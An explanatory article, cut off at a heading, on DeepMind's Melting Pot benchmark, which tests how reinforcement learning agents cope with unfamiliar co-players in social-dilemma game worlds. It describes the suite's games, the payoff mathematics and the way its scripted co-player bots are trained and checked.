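# Melting Pot and Other Tests of How AI Agents Cope with Unfamiliar Partners

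## Why agents are tested with partners they have not met

Melting Pot is a suite of tests for AI agents that share a world with other agents. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released it in July 2021 and expanded it in November 2022. The agents under test have usually learned together in small simulated worlds, where they gather food, cook or fight over territory. Melting Pot puts them back in a world they know but replaces some of their partners with agents they have not met. The score measures how well the agents under test do in the new group.

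### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (in Melting Pot, a small picture of its surroundings), chooses an action such as stepping forward or turning left, and sometimes collects a reward, which is a number such as +1 for eating an apple. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has seen and done so far. One run of the game from start to finish is an *episode*, and a player's *return* is the total reward it collects in that episode. Training adjusts the policy over a very large number of episodes to increase the expected return. Nobody tells the agent which action was right or, in Melting Pot, what the rules of the game are.

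Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in one world. Each needs partners to train with, and the other learners are the easiest to use. In *self-play*, agents train only with copies of themselves or with other members of their own population. By the end of training, the agents have adapted to one another.

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov game. At every moment the world is in some state, of which each player sees only a part. All players act at once. The state and their combined actions determine how likely each possible next state is, and every player receives a reward of its own. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. In symbols, following Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning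 with Melting Pot*, a game with N players has a set of states S, a set of observations X and a set of actions A, together with:

- an observation function O : S × {1, …, N} → X, which gives what player i sees in a given state;
- a transition function T : S × Aᴺ → Δ(S), where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states;
- a reward function r : S × Aᴺ × {1, …, N} → ℝ, which gives each player a number at each step.

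A policy πᵢ maps player i's own history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the actions in A. The list of all N players' policies is π = (π₁, π₂, …), and Rᵢ(π) is player i's expected return. The per-capita return is the mean of these expected returns, (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ(π).

Rᵢ depends on the whole list π, so πᵢ has no return on its own. Any score for an agent measures how it does with particular partners, and if those are always the partners it trained with, the score may reveal very little about how it would do with others.

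### How a perfect score can hide a failure

Suppose two warehouses each train a fleet of robots in a simulated copy of the same narrow aisle. Two robots that meet head-on earn a point each if they get past one another and nothing if they jam. The robots in one warehouse all learn to keep to their own right, and those in the other to their own left, so both fleets score a perfect 1 per meeting. If a robot from the right-keeping warehouse is then moved to the left-keeping one, it jams every time it meets another robot head-on, although nothing in either fleet's training record hints at this. The robots jam because they face each other, so one robot's right is on the same side of the aisle as the other's left.

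Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a similar collision problem, and also a simpler game in which the agents that score higher in training do worse with partners they have not met. Two players each pull one of ten levers without consulting. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, but the players get nothing unless they both pull the same one. Agents trained by self-play settle arbitrarily on one of the nine and score 1. But two agents from separate training runs will agree only about one time in nine, for an average of roughly 0.11. Agents that chose the 0.9 lever would score 0.9 in training and 0.9 with each other, even if they had never met.

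But if the strangers were themselves trained by ordinary self-play, none of them will pull the 0.9 lever, and an agent can do no better than guess among the other nine. What counts as playing well with strangers therefore depends on who the strangers are, and the designers of any benchmark of this kind have to choose them.

The same problem appears in real training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-play can produce highly specialised conventions that do not carry over to new partners. Their proposed training method, which discourages arbitrary choices between symmetric options, raised scores between independently trained agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi. But the problem persisted in *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study built on a cooking game. Self-play agents had learned to put an ingredient on the middle counter as a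 signal. When paired with an unknown partner, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish, and none of the training methods in the study solved this.

### Where interests agree and where they conflict

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, where unfamiliar opponents matter much less. With two players, these games are *zero-sum*: one player's gain is the other's loss. An optimal strategy in such a game guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so an opponent's unfamiliar habits cannot make the result worse than that. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) contrasts these games with those that are not two-player and zero-sum, where self-play can settle into any of several incompatible conventions. Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee covers only optimal play, and a policy that is merely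 strong can still have a weakness that its training partners never found.

The aisle and lever examples are *common-interest* games, in which everyone receives the same reward and the only difficulty is agreeing on how to get it. Most situations in life, and most in Melting Pot, are *mixed-motive* games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Melting Pot includes a version with these payoffs, player A's first:

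| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one more point by defecting whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A situation like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect, is called a *social dilemma*.

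Researchers often use a somewhat wider definition, which *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states as inequalities. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (here 3 > 1), more than being exploited (3 > 0), and more than the average of exploiting and being exploited (3 > 2). Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. One is greed, where exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (4 > 3), and the other is fear, where defecting against a defector yields more than being exploited by one (1 > 0).

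*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) points out that real social dilemmas unfold over time, which a table with two choices doesn't capture. It therefore extends the inequalities to Markov games, which have no single "cooperate" action. Players might instead cooperate by cleaning a river, or by leaving the last apple on a tree so that the patch grows back.

Agents that score the same in self-play can score differently with unfamiliar partners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one population might learn always to cooperate, while another learns to cooperate until a partner defects and to defect from then on. Both populations earn 3 per round among themselves, so their self-play scores are the same. With a partner that always defects, the unconditional cooperators get 0 every round, while the conditional cooperators get 0 in the first round and 1 in each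 round after that.

Leibo and colleagues saw a similar result in their first experiments. They trained some agents on the group's average reward instead of the individual's, and in two of the games these *prosocial variants* roughly matched their selfish counterparts during training. With unfamiliar co-players, their performance fell much closer to that of an agent acting at random. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the prosocial agents had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

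### Strangers as a test set

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely guard against this sort of self-deception by testing the model on examples kept out of training. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became a common benchmark for this kind of test. Leibo and colleagues wanted to bring the same practice to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which had no broadly accepted test set in 2021.

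Test sets for reinforcement learning agents were hard to build because adding a test environment is more like designing and programming a new computer game than labelling another photograph, and a decent test set needs dozens. But when several agents share a world, each one is part of the environment that the others face, so changing the co-players changes the task even if the map and the rules stay the same. A policy that is effective against one set of co-players may be useless against another. A designer can therefore build one game, train several populations of co-players for it, and keep them all for testing. Reinforcement learning thus replaces much of the work that game designers would otherwise have to do. The first release of Melting Pot had about 85 tests built from 21 games, or roughly four per game.

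Researchers had tested against unfamiliar opponents before Melting Pot. Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between submitted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma around 1980, and DeepMind tried its StarCraft II agents on opponents held back from training. Leibo and colleagues turned the practice into a reusable benchmark that covers many kinds of game.

Melting Pot's design follows an "equation": substrate + background population = scenario. The *substrate* is the game world without its inhabitants, which includes the map, objects, rules and rewards. The *background population* is the set of unfamiliar co-players. The tester places agents from the *focal population*, the one under test, into the *scenario*. These agents may train in the substrate as much as their designers like, but not in the scenario. The test is *zero-shot*, meaning they get no further training once it begins.

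The motivating example is a manufacturer that trains a fleet of self-driving cars, each of which will act on its own. The company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will soon make up most of the traffic. The proportion might change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls a model or a government bans human driving. Driving can also be a social dilemma, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues noted in *Melting Pot* (2021), the post that announced the suite. Every car has a reason to get its own passenger there quickly, but if they all drive aggressively, the road becomes congested for everyone.

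The 2021 paper uses this example to derive three requirements for a trained population. Its members should perform well in a range of situations where individuals depend on one another. They should cope with individuals they never met in training, who may well be human. They should also pass a "universalization" test of what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. The project's later GitHub page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, keeps the first two requirements but omits universalization.

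Researchers who study how to test generalization think the argument for tests that take little work to build holds only within limits, and the suite's designers acknowledge the main one. A fleet of cars can fail because of snow or because of other drivers, and new co-players test only for the second kind of failure. Agents may train on the substrate without restriction, so a high score is no evidence that they could handle a new map. The approach also saves less work than the equation suggests, because somebody still has to decide how the unfamiliar co-players should behave, train them, and check that they behave that way.

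### From 2021 to 2026

- July 2021: DeepMind launches Melting Pot with 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.
- November 2022: Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe an enlarged suite of over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, now with games in which players have different roles. They also explain the name: mixing two populations resembles what happens when people from many cultures immigrate to the same place.
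- 2023: Researchers compete on Melting Pot at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on it.
- 2024: A follow-up contest at NeurIPS moves to language-model agents that deal with each other in text, using a framework named Concordia. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* presents it as building on the 2023 event.
- 2025: SocialJax offers social-dilemma games written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) follows in October 2026, with environments that keep changing.

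When the developers enlarged Melting Pot for version 2.0, they also removed every substrate, scenario and co-player of the first version and put new ones in their place, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. Scores from 2021 and from after November 2022 therefore come from different tests, even where a game kept its name.

The suite has changed little since. The developers last added scenarios in June 2024, when they published those from the 2023 contest. Version 2.4.0, the newest release in the Ecosyste.ms list, came out in December 2024 and mostly fixed mistakes. MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), a software directory entry, dates the repository's latest activity to 9 April 2026. Much of that activity is probably housekeeping, since automated accounts proposed 43 of the 44 code changes in the year to August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Researchers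 still use the suite. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), a May 2026 paper on controlling many game characters with one shared policy, used version 2.4.0 for some of its experiments.

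## The game worlds and the social problems they pose

Every Melting Pot substrate is a small two-dimensional world of square cells. Agents see and move in much the same way in all of them, and each substrate's rules determine which social problem they face. This section describes the rules of the 2022 release, as reported by Agapiou and colleagues. The 2021 rules sometimes differed.

### What an agent sees and does

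An agent sees a window of 11 × 11 cells as a colour image of 88 × 88 pixels. The window extends nine rows ahead of the agent, one row behind and five columns to either side, though a few substrates use a smaller one. In the game Clean Up, the whole map measures 30 cells by 21, judging by the image size given in meltingpot-pz's *Clean Up*, the documentation of an independent copy of the game. An agent there sees at most about a fifth of the map, so it cannot see much of what the others do.

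An agent can step forward, backward, left or right, and turn left or right. Most other actions fire a beam a short distance ahead. A zapping beam usually knocks another player out of the game for a while, and some substrates have beams for cleaning, mining or giving things away. Clean Up has nine actions: the six movements, zapping, cleaning and doing nothing. People can play it too, using keyboard controls that Google DeepMind supplies with the code.

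Leibo and colleagues built games for two to sixteen players, most for about eight. Episodes originally lasted 1,000 steps by default. Lengths now vary more, up to 3,000 steps in Hidden Agenda, and some games end at random. Most of the games built on payoff matrices, for instance, run for 1,000 steps and then have a 10% chance of ending after each further 100, for an average of about 2,000 steps. The random ending matters in a repeated dilemma because a player who knew which round was the last could defect in it without losing any future cooperation.

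### Clean Up: paying for what everyone uses

Seven players share an orchard and a river. A player receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in the river. Players can remove pollution with a cleaning beam, but its range is short, so they have to leave the orchard to use it, and they receive no direct reward for cleaning.

This is a *public goods* problem: somebody has to bear a cost to provide something that everyone can use. The game comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, where apple growth falls in a straight line as waste accumulates. With the default settings that meltingpot-pz lists for Melting Pot, growth peaks at 0.05 when the river is clean and stops when 40% of it is dirty. If d is the dirty fraction, a straight line between those two points gives

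growth rate = 0.05 × (1 − d / 0.4), for d below 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

When 20% of the river is dirty, the growth rate halves. From step 50 on, each step has a 50% chance of polluting one more cell, so if the group stops cleaning, the harvest shrinks and then falls to zero.

(Readers who go to the papers may be puzzled by a sentence according to which apples grow at a rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river. It is a slip for pollution. The same wording is in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) and in both Melting Pot papers.)

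Apples grow best when two players clean the river at the same time, according to Agapiou and colleagues. The other five can then eat, and every player would rather eat than clean. If too many players clean, ripe apples go uneaten.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the game is a social dilemma using a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, because a payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) are the average returns of cooperators and defectors when ℓ players cooperate. If ℓ of the others cooperate, the remaining player gets R_c(ℓ + 1) by cooperating and R_d(ℓ) by defecting. The diagram plots these two returns against ℓ. Fear appears as a defection curve above the cooperation curve when few others cooperate, and greed as the same gap when many do.

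To draw the curves, the researchers needed agents they could make cooperate or defect. They removed the cleaning action from some agents, which forced those agents to free-ride, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. The resulting curves met the conditions for a social dilemma. The researchers also call the dilemma *intertemporal*, because defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon and the damage comes later. This delay makes learning difficult, because agents have to connect a bare orchard with their failure to clean many steps earlier.

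Their version had five players and a different form of punishment, in which a player could give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another. In Melting Pot, a zap instead removes its target for 50 steps. This gives a selfish player a reason to zap, because it leaves one fewer rival in the orchard, but it can also remove a player who would have cleaned.

### Commons Harvest: leaving enough to regrow

Cooperators in Clean Up have to do some work, while those in Commons Harvest have to limit how many apples they eat. Players again get 1 point for each apple. An eaten apple can grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain in the twelve cells within a distance of two.

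| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| one | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| none | 0 | never |

If a player eats one apple from an isolated two-by-two block, three are left nearby and a new one grows in the gap in about 40 steps. A player who always leaves three can therefore pick roughly 25 apples in 1,000 steps, while a player who strips the block gets four and nothing grows there again.

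A player alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over. When there are several players, another may eat any apple that one leaves, so each is tempted to take it first. This is the *tragedy of the commons*, in which people who share a resource ruin it even though they would all be better off preserving it. The regrowth rule is harsher than in Hughes and colleagues' earlier version, which used the same twelve cells but let apples regrow twice as fast beside three others and five times as fast beside one.

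Three maps share this rule and differ in their walls:

- **Open** has no rooms to defend, so a patch survives only if every player who comes near it shows restraint, or if the others drive the greedy ones off with their zapping beams. It had sixteen players in 2021 and has seven now.
- **Closed** puts the apples in rooms with a single entrance. One player can hold a room by zapping whoever approaches, and can then harvest slowly without worrying about the rest. The walls turn a hard problem for a group into easier problems for individuals.
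- **Partnership** has an apple-growing area with two entrances, so two players have to guard it together. Each relies on the other to keep its door shut and not to overharvest.

On the last two maps, the apples survive because most players cannot reach them. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that this is unequal. Players could collect just as many apples in total by taking turns in the rooms, but the researchers had never seen agents learn to do this on their own, and the main score, an average over the tested agents, would not reward the fairer arrangement.

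A smaller game, Factory of the Commons, also depends on using a resource sustainably. Three players feed blue cubes into machines. One kind of machine produces an apple and returns a cube, while the other produces two apples but uses up the cube. The cubes never regenerate, so a player who keeps using the second kind can exhaust the supply and stop production for everyone.

### Territory and Coins: property and harm to others

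In Territory, players earn reward by owning walls. A player claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint up to two cells. The paint dries in 25 steps (100 in the 2021 version), and the wall then gives its owner reward at a rate of 0.01 per step until someone paints over it.

Players also have a zapping beam. Two hits permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode, and a removed player's walls all become unclaimed. Players can therefore gain land by attacking others, although the fight may destroy the walls they are fighting over.

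No rule sets the borders, and the players cannot discuss them. On the Rooms map, nine players start in separate rooms, which suggest an obvious division. A player who breaks out to invade a neighbour leaves its own room undefended, which gives a third player reason to invade in turn, so one invasion can lead to fighting among all the players. On the Open map, nine players start close together, away from the walls, and some areas have more walls than others. In Inside Out, five players move inward through a maze that changes every episode, so they cannot memorize one set of borders. Painting can also cause conflict, because a player can paint through a wall two cells thick to the far side, and anyone standing there may well take this as aggression.

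Coins is a much simpler game in which two players collect coins in a room, and each coin matches the colour of one of them. A player gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players ignore colour, about half the coins they collect are mismatched, so the average coin is worth 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 to the pair. If each collects only its own colour, every coin is worth 1. A player still gains by collecting every coin it can, at least until its partner retaliates, so the incentives resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma.

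Harm and benefit are just as immediate in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game. A red mushroom gives 1 point to its eater. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five players (0.4 each), and the eater is frozen for five steps while digesting it. A blue one gives 3 points, none of which go to the eater. Red is the selfish choice, but if all five players eat only red, the mushrooms run out.

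### Cooking and chemistry: dividing the work

Players in Collaborative Cooking have little conflict of interest. They put tomatoes in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, in kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*. The floor plan determines how they need to coordinate. On the Forced map, one player can reach the tomatoes and plates and the other can reach the pots and the delivery point, so neither can serve a dish alone. On the Asymmetric map, both players can do every task, but each is closer to different ones, so they do better by specialising. In the Cramped kitchen, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. The largest of the seven kitchens holds nine players and has a gap that only one can pass through at a time, so it makes sense to pass ingredients across the counter.

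In Chemistry, players carry molecules one at a time, and molecules react when they come near each other. Some reactions form cycles that produce food but need energy to run. Combining the by-products of two different cycles creates new energy, so the group has to keep both running. In one version, a third cycle gives larger rewards but uses energy faster, and a group that turns to it too early runs out of energy. Some versions add a distractor, a molecule that gives a small, steady reward to anyone holding it. Learning agents discover this quickly and then tend to stop exploring, although the cycles give larger rewards.

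In Boat Race, players also choose their partners. Six players cross a river in two-seat boats, eight times per episode. If both rowers paddle, the boat advances one cell every three steps. If either flails an oar instead, the boat has a 10% chance of moving at each step, and a rower who paddles beside a flailing partner loses half a point. Players have 75 steps before each race to pair up, so a rower who watched the previous race can avoid those who flailed.

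### Mining, gifts and trade: trust and exchange

In Coop Mining, working together earns more than working alone but is riskier. Anyone can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold gives two miners 8 points each, but only if exactly two strike it within three steps. If nobody joins in, or too many do, the gold gives no points and the first miner has wasted time it could have spent on iron. The players have no conflict over the best outcome, but a cautious miner may still stick to iron for lack of a reliable partner.

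Gift Refinements requires more trust, because the first player to give something away has no guarantee of getting anything back. Players collect tokens and score 1 point for each one they consume. A raw token becomes three refined tokens when a player gives it away, and a refined token becomes three more at the next gift, after which the tokens stop multiplying. Suppose the first player gives away one raw token. The second player now has three and returns one of them, which becomes three more. The first player ends up with three tokens and the second with two, from an original total of one. But the second player could have consumed all three instead. The game is based on the trust game of behavioural economics, in which an experimenter triples a gift and the recipient decides how much to send back.

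In Fruit Market, players trade apples and bananas. Apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. Players post offers, such as two apples for one banana, and a trade takes place when two players with matching offers are close together. meltingpot-pz's *fruit market* documents an independent copy of the game, in which players must be within four cells of each other to trade, and earn the most by specialising and then trading. Players also have to manage their hunger and stamina, and crossing a river drains stamina. Since no rule sets the price, a newcomer has to find out what the local farmers will accept. If prices differ across the map, a player could profit by buying in one place and selling in another.

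### Teams, herds and hidden roles

In Paintball, a red team plays against a blue team. Players use beams to paint the ground in their team's colour. They are tougher when standing on their own colour and cannot walk over the other team's. In Capture the Flag, a team scores by carrying the opposing flag to its own base. In King of the Hill, it scores by keeping at least 80% of a central area in its colour. The teams are in pure conflict, but teammates share the same interests completely, so a team of good shots can still lose if its players don't coordinate.

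In Predator-Prey, prey are safe in a herd because a predator cannot eat its target when prey outnumber predators within three cells, not counting prey that are eating an acorn. But prey that leave the herd reach food first, and an acorn is worth 18 apples. Acorns take a long time to eat, and prey cannot move while eating them. On some maps, prey can carry acorns into tall grass, which predators cannot enter, and eat them there.

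Hidden Agenda resembles party games such as Mafia. Four crewmates collect gems while one impostor, whom they cannot identify by looking, tries to freeze them. Every 200 steps, or when the impostor fires with another player in view, all five go to a room and spend 25 steps voting on whom to expel. They can see one another's votes and change their own. The crew wins by depositing 32 gems or expelling the impostor, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate remains active. A crewmate has to judge the others by how they move and vote.

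### Payoff matrices turned into places

Many of the substrates have names ending in "in the matrix" and are based on the small payoff tables of game theory. A player chooses between "cooperate" and "defect" by walking around and collecting coloured objects that stand for each choice, rather than by picking one directly. It then zaps another player to trigger an encounter. Players can see only their own inventory, so they have to watch what a partner picks up.

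An inventory is a list of counts, ρ = (ρ₁, …, ρ_K), one for each of the K possible choices. It determines a *mixed strategy*, which is a set of probabilities over the choices:

vᵢ = ρᵢ / Σⱼ ρⱼ

The player who zaps is the row player and the target is the column player, except in one asymmetric game. Their rewards are

r_row = v_rowᵀ A_row v_col and r_col = v_rowᵀ A_col v_col,

where A_row and A_col are the payoff matrices of the two players. In words, the game multiplies each entry of the matrix by the probability that the two players' choices meet there, and adds up the results. Nobody rolls a die. Each player simply receives the average payoff of its mix against the other's.

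In the prisoner's dilemma of the 2022 release, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the 2021 version, defecting against a cooperator earned a reward of 4, so the temptation to defect is now larger. Each player's inventory begins with one object of each kind. Suppose player 1 collects three green "cooperate" objects and player 2 collects two red "defect" objects. With "cooperate" objects listed first, their inventories are (4, 1) and (1, 3), so their strategies are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.75).

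Against player 2's mix, player 1 would earn 3 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.75 by purely cooperating and 5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2 by purely defecting. Player 1 cooperates with weight 0.8 and defects with weight 0.2, so its reward is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = **1.0**. Against player 1's mix, player 2 would earn 2.4 by purely cooperating and 4.2 by purely defecting, so its reward is 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 4.2 = **3.75**.

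The dilemma is still present in the game world. Each player would have received 2.76 if both had held (4, 1), but only about 1.69 if both had held (1, 3). Yet a player earns more with (1, 3) than with (4, 1), whichever of the two inventories the other player holds.

The starting objects prevent players from committing entirely to one choice. In a game with two choices, a player who collects k objects of one kind plays that choice with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is two thirds after one object and 90% after eight. Committing firmly therefore takes time, during which a partner may notice. In 2021 most of these games started players with an empty inventory, so collecting a single object committed a player completely.

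Several other classic games use the same mechanism. The figures for Stag Hunt, Rationalizable Coordination and Running with Scissors come from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | Payoffs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | two doves get 3 each; a hawk gets 5 from a dove, who gets 2; two hawks get 0 | who gives way |
| Stag Hunt | two stag hunters get 4 each; a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0; hare always pays 2 | whether to risk relying on the other |
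| Pure Coordination | 1 each for matching on any of three colours, otherwise 0 | settling on an arbitrary convention |
| Rationalizable Coordination | a match pays 1, 2 or 3 depending on the colour | settling on the best convention |
| Bach or Stravinsky | a match pays 3 to the player who prefers that composer and 2 to the other | agreeing although one side gains more |
| Running with Scissors (rock, paper, scissors) | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | guessing and bluffing |

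Most of these games come in two forms. *Arena* has eight players, who can choose whom to zap, and each encounter removes both players from the game for 50 steps. *Repeated* has two players, who return after five steps. Once trained, they usually meet more than 50 times in an episode, so they have many chances to retaliate or forgive. After each encounter, both inventories reset to one object of each kind. In 2021, only the player with the lower reward left the game, for 200 steps, and in some games the winner kept its objects.

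### The designers' own map of the suite, and its gaps

Leibo and colleagues drew up a table that marks which social concepts each of the 21 original substrates involves. These are some of its rows:

| Concept | Substrates marked |
|---|---|
| Free riding | Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest (a berry-planting game), Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles |
| Property or ownership | King of the Hill, Commons Harvest (Closed and Partnership), Territory |
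| Fair resource sharing | Clean Up, Commons Harvest, Territory, Allelopathic Harvest, Chemistry |
| Task partitioning | Paintball, Clean Up, Collaborative Cooking, Chemistry |
| Deception | Running with Scissors, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest |
| Stubbornness | Territory, Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest |

They warn that the table is "only intended as a rough guide" and not a serious attempt at a theory of multi-agent situations. Agapiou and colleagues repeat the warning for the enlarged suite. The marks record the designers' judgement of what might matter in a game, and an agent can do well in a game marked "deception" without deceiving anyone. Some of the choices are also debatable. For example, Commons Harvest: Open has no mark for free riding, although a player who strips patches while the others hold back is surely benefiting from their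 restraint.

Leibo and colleagues list three kinds of interaction that the first release left out. Communication and language are the largest omission, though they saw no reason why later scenarios could not include them. The 2022 games come closest, with fixed signals such as offers in Fruit Market and votes in Hidden Agenda. But a crewmate in Hidden Agenda cannot accuse anyone or explain where it was, which is most of what people do in such games. Daycare, a game for a parent and a child, is built around the lack of language. The child can eat only one kind of fruit and cannot reach the trees, while the parent can reach them but cannot tell the fruits apart. The child has to show what it wants by repeatedly trying to pick it until the parent helps.

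The suite also has no turn-based games like chess or poker, since all players act at every step. It has no realistic physics either. Players step from cell to cell and never have to balance, grip or throw anything, so the suite leaves out the physical side of teamwork, such as two robots carrying a table down a staircase.

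## How the unfamiliar co-players are built

The co-players that a tested agent meets in Melting Pot are called *bots*. Nearly all are also reinforcement learning agents, which the suite's designers trained in the same game worlds and then froze. A scenario may need a bot that free-rides for a whole episode, or one that forgives a single defection but not two, but ordinary training gives designers little control over such behavior. Leibo and colleagues therefore build bots in three steps, which they call specification, training and quality control.

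### Rewarding the behaviour directly

The designer decides how the bot should behave, then looks for a reward that will produce that behavior. The game software emits an *event* whenever something notable happens, such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player, and an event can depend on who was involved or where it took place. The designer can attach a training reward to any of these events, regardless of what the game itself rewards.

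A bot is much easier to produce than a good player because its designer can directly reward the desired behavior. For example, a designer who wants a dedicated cleaner for Clean Up can reward each act of cleaning. The bot then gets immediate feedback, without the long delay that makes the game hard to learn, and doesn't have to learn whether cleaning is worthwhile.

The difference is large in Capture the Flag, where players acting at random rarely capture a flag and so have little to learn from. The bots for this game received 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 if the opponent was carrying the flag, 3 for returning their own flag, 5 for picking up the other team's and 25 for capturing it. Researchers may also train their own agents on such rewards, which is partly why Agapiou and colleagues published this scheme. The rewards are switched off in the test, and the tested agents do not see the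 events that earn them.

Penalties can also shape a bot's behavior. The "pacifists" in Commons Harvest never zap anyone because they lost reward in training whenever they fired the beam. Other bots behave as they do because of the bots they trained with. The aggressors in Territory trained on the game's normal reward, but alongside bots that earned extra for zapping. They learned to fight while still pursuing land, which a direct reward for zapping might not have achieved.

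Some bots took almost no additional work to make. The "semi-skilled apprentice chef" in Collaborative Cooking is the skilled chef saved earlier in its training. For Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game, Agapiou and colleagues looked through a larger set of trained bots and picked those that happened to plant more berries of one colour.

### The puppet method

A single reward is a clumsy way to train a bot to switch from one behaviour to another. For such bots, the designers use a method called *puppet*, in which one neural network learns to perform several behaviours on command and a short script gives the commands.

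1. The designer chooses a few events as goals, for example cleaning the river and eating an apple. A vector g represents the current goal, with a 1 in that goal's position and 0 everywhere else.
2. The network turns g into a list of learned numbers, the *embedding* e(g), and feeds it into its memory together with what it has extracted from the image.
3. The network produces several policies π_z(a | x), each of which gives a probability to every action a after the observations x. It then mixes them:

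   π(a | x) = Σ_z α_z(e) π_z(a | x), with α_z(e) = exp(e_z) / Σ_k exp(e_k).

The second formula, softmax, turns the embedding into positive weights that add up to 1. During training, the goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following the current goal. The 2022 version also learns a separate estimate of future reward for each goal. After training, a Python script picks the goals using rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".

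Suppose the bot has three policies and the river is in view. The first policy fires the cleaning beam with probability 0.9, and each of the other two does so with probability 0.1. If the embedding for "clean" is (2, 0, 0), the first policy gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others share the remaining 0.21, so the bot cleans with probability 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 0.73. If the embedding for "eat" is (0, 2, 0), the first policy's weight drops to 0.11 and the probability of cleaning to about 0.19. In the real network, the embedding also changes the policies through the memory. The network learns the weights instead of having a person assign a policy to each goal, so two goals can share a skill that both need, such as walking around obstacles.

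### A bot that cleans only when others do

The best-known puppet is in Clean Up. Its script sets the goal to "clean" when enough other players are cleaning and to "eat" otherwise. In 2021, the threshold was one other cleaner for the ordinary version and two for a "suspicious" version. The 2022 descriptions raise these thresholds to two and three. Because the script works from events rather than the image, the bot can presumably react to cleaning outside its view.

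Even this simple rule makes the bot hard to cooperate with. In one 2021 scenario, six tested agents share the river with one suspicious bot. Apples grow most efficiently with two cleaners, but when two tested agents clean, the bot joins them and makes three. An agent that has learned to eat whenever there are more than two cleaners will then leave. This leaves the bot with only one other cleaner, so it leaves too, and the remaining agent cannot keep the river clean alone. The group does best by keeping three cleaners, although two would otherwise be ideal.

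A 2022 scenario puts two tested agents among five suspicious bots. Once all five bots are cleaning, each keeps cleaning because the other four are, so the tested agents can eat for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues write that the tested agents need to clean only once, at the start, with at least three of them taking part, but the scenario has only two. Either the bots sometimes clean without being prompted, or the written rule differs from the one in the code.

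### Training and checking the bots

The bots also meet strangers in a test, so they can have the same weakness that Melting Pot measures in the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues try to prevent this by training the bots with partners that are likely to resemble those agents. In Running with Scissors, for instance, specialists in rock, paper and scissors trained alongside "free" bots that played for the game's real reward. The free bots give the specialists experience with something like an ordinary opponent before the test, and the designers usually leave them out of the finished scenario.

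The designers test each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, only some of which trained with it. If a bot was trained to bring about a certain event and doesn't, they reject it. This catches a bot that never learned the behavior, but can miss one that fails occasionally. A bot that fails in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of getting through 10 episodes without a failure, and a 21% chance of getting through 30. The other bots in these trials may also behave quite differently from the agents that researchers test years later.

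### The cast of characters

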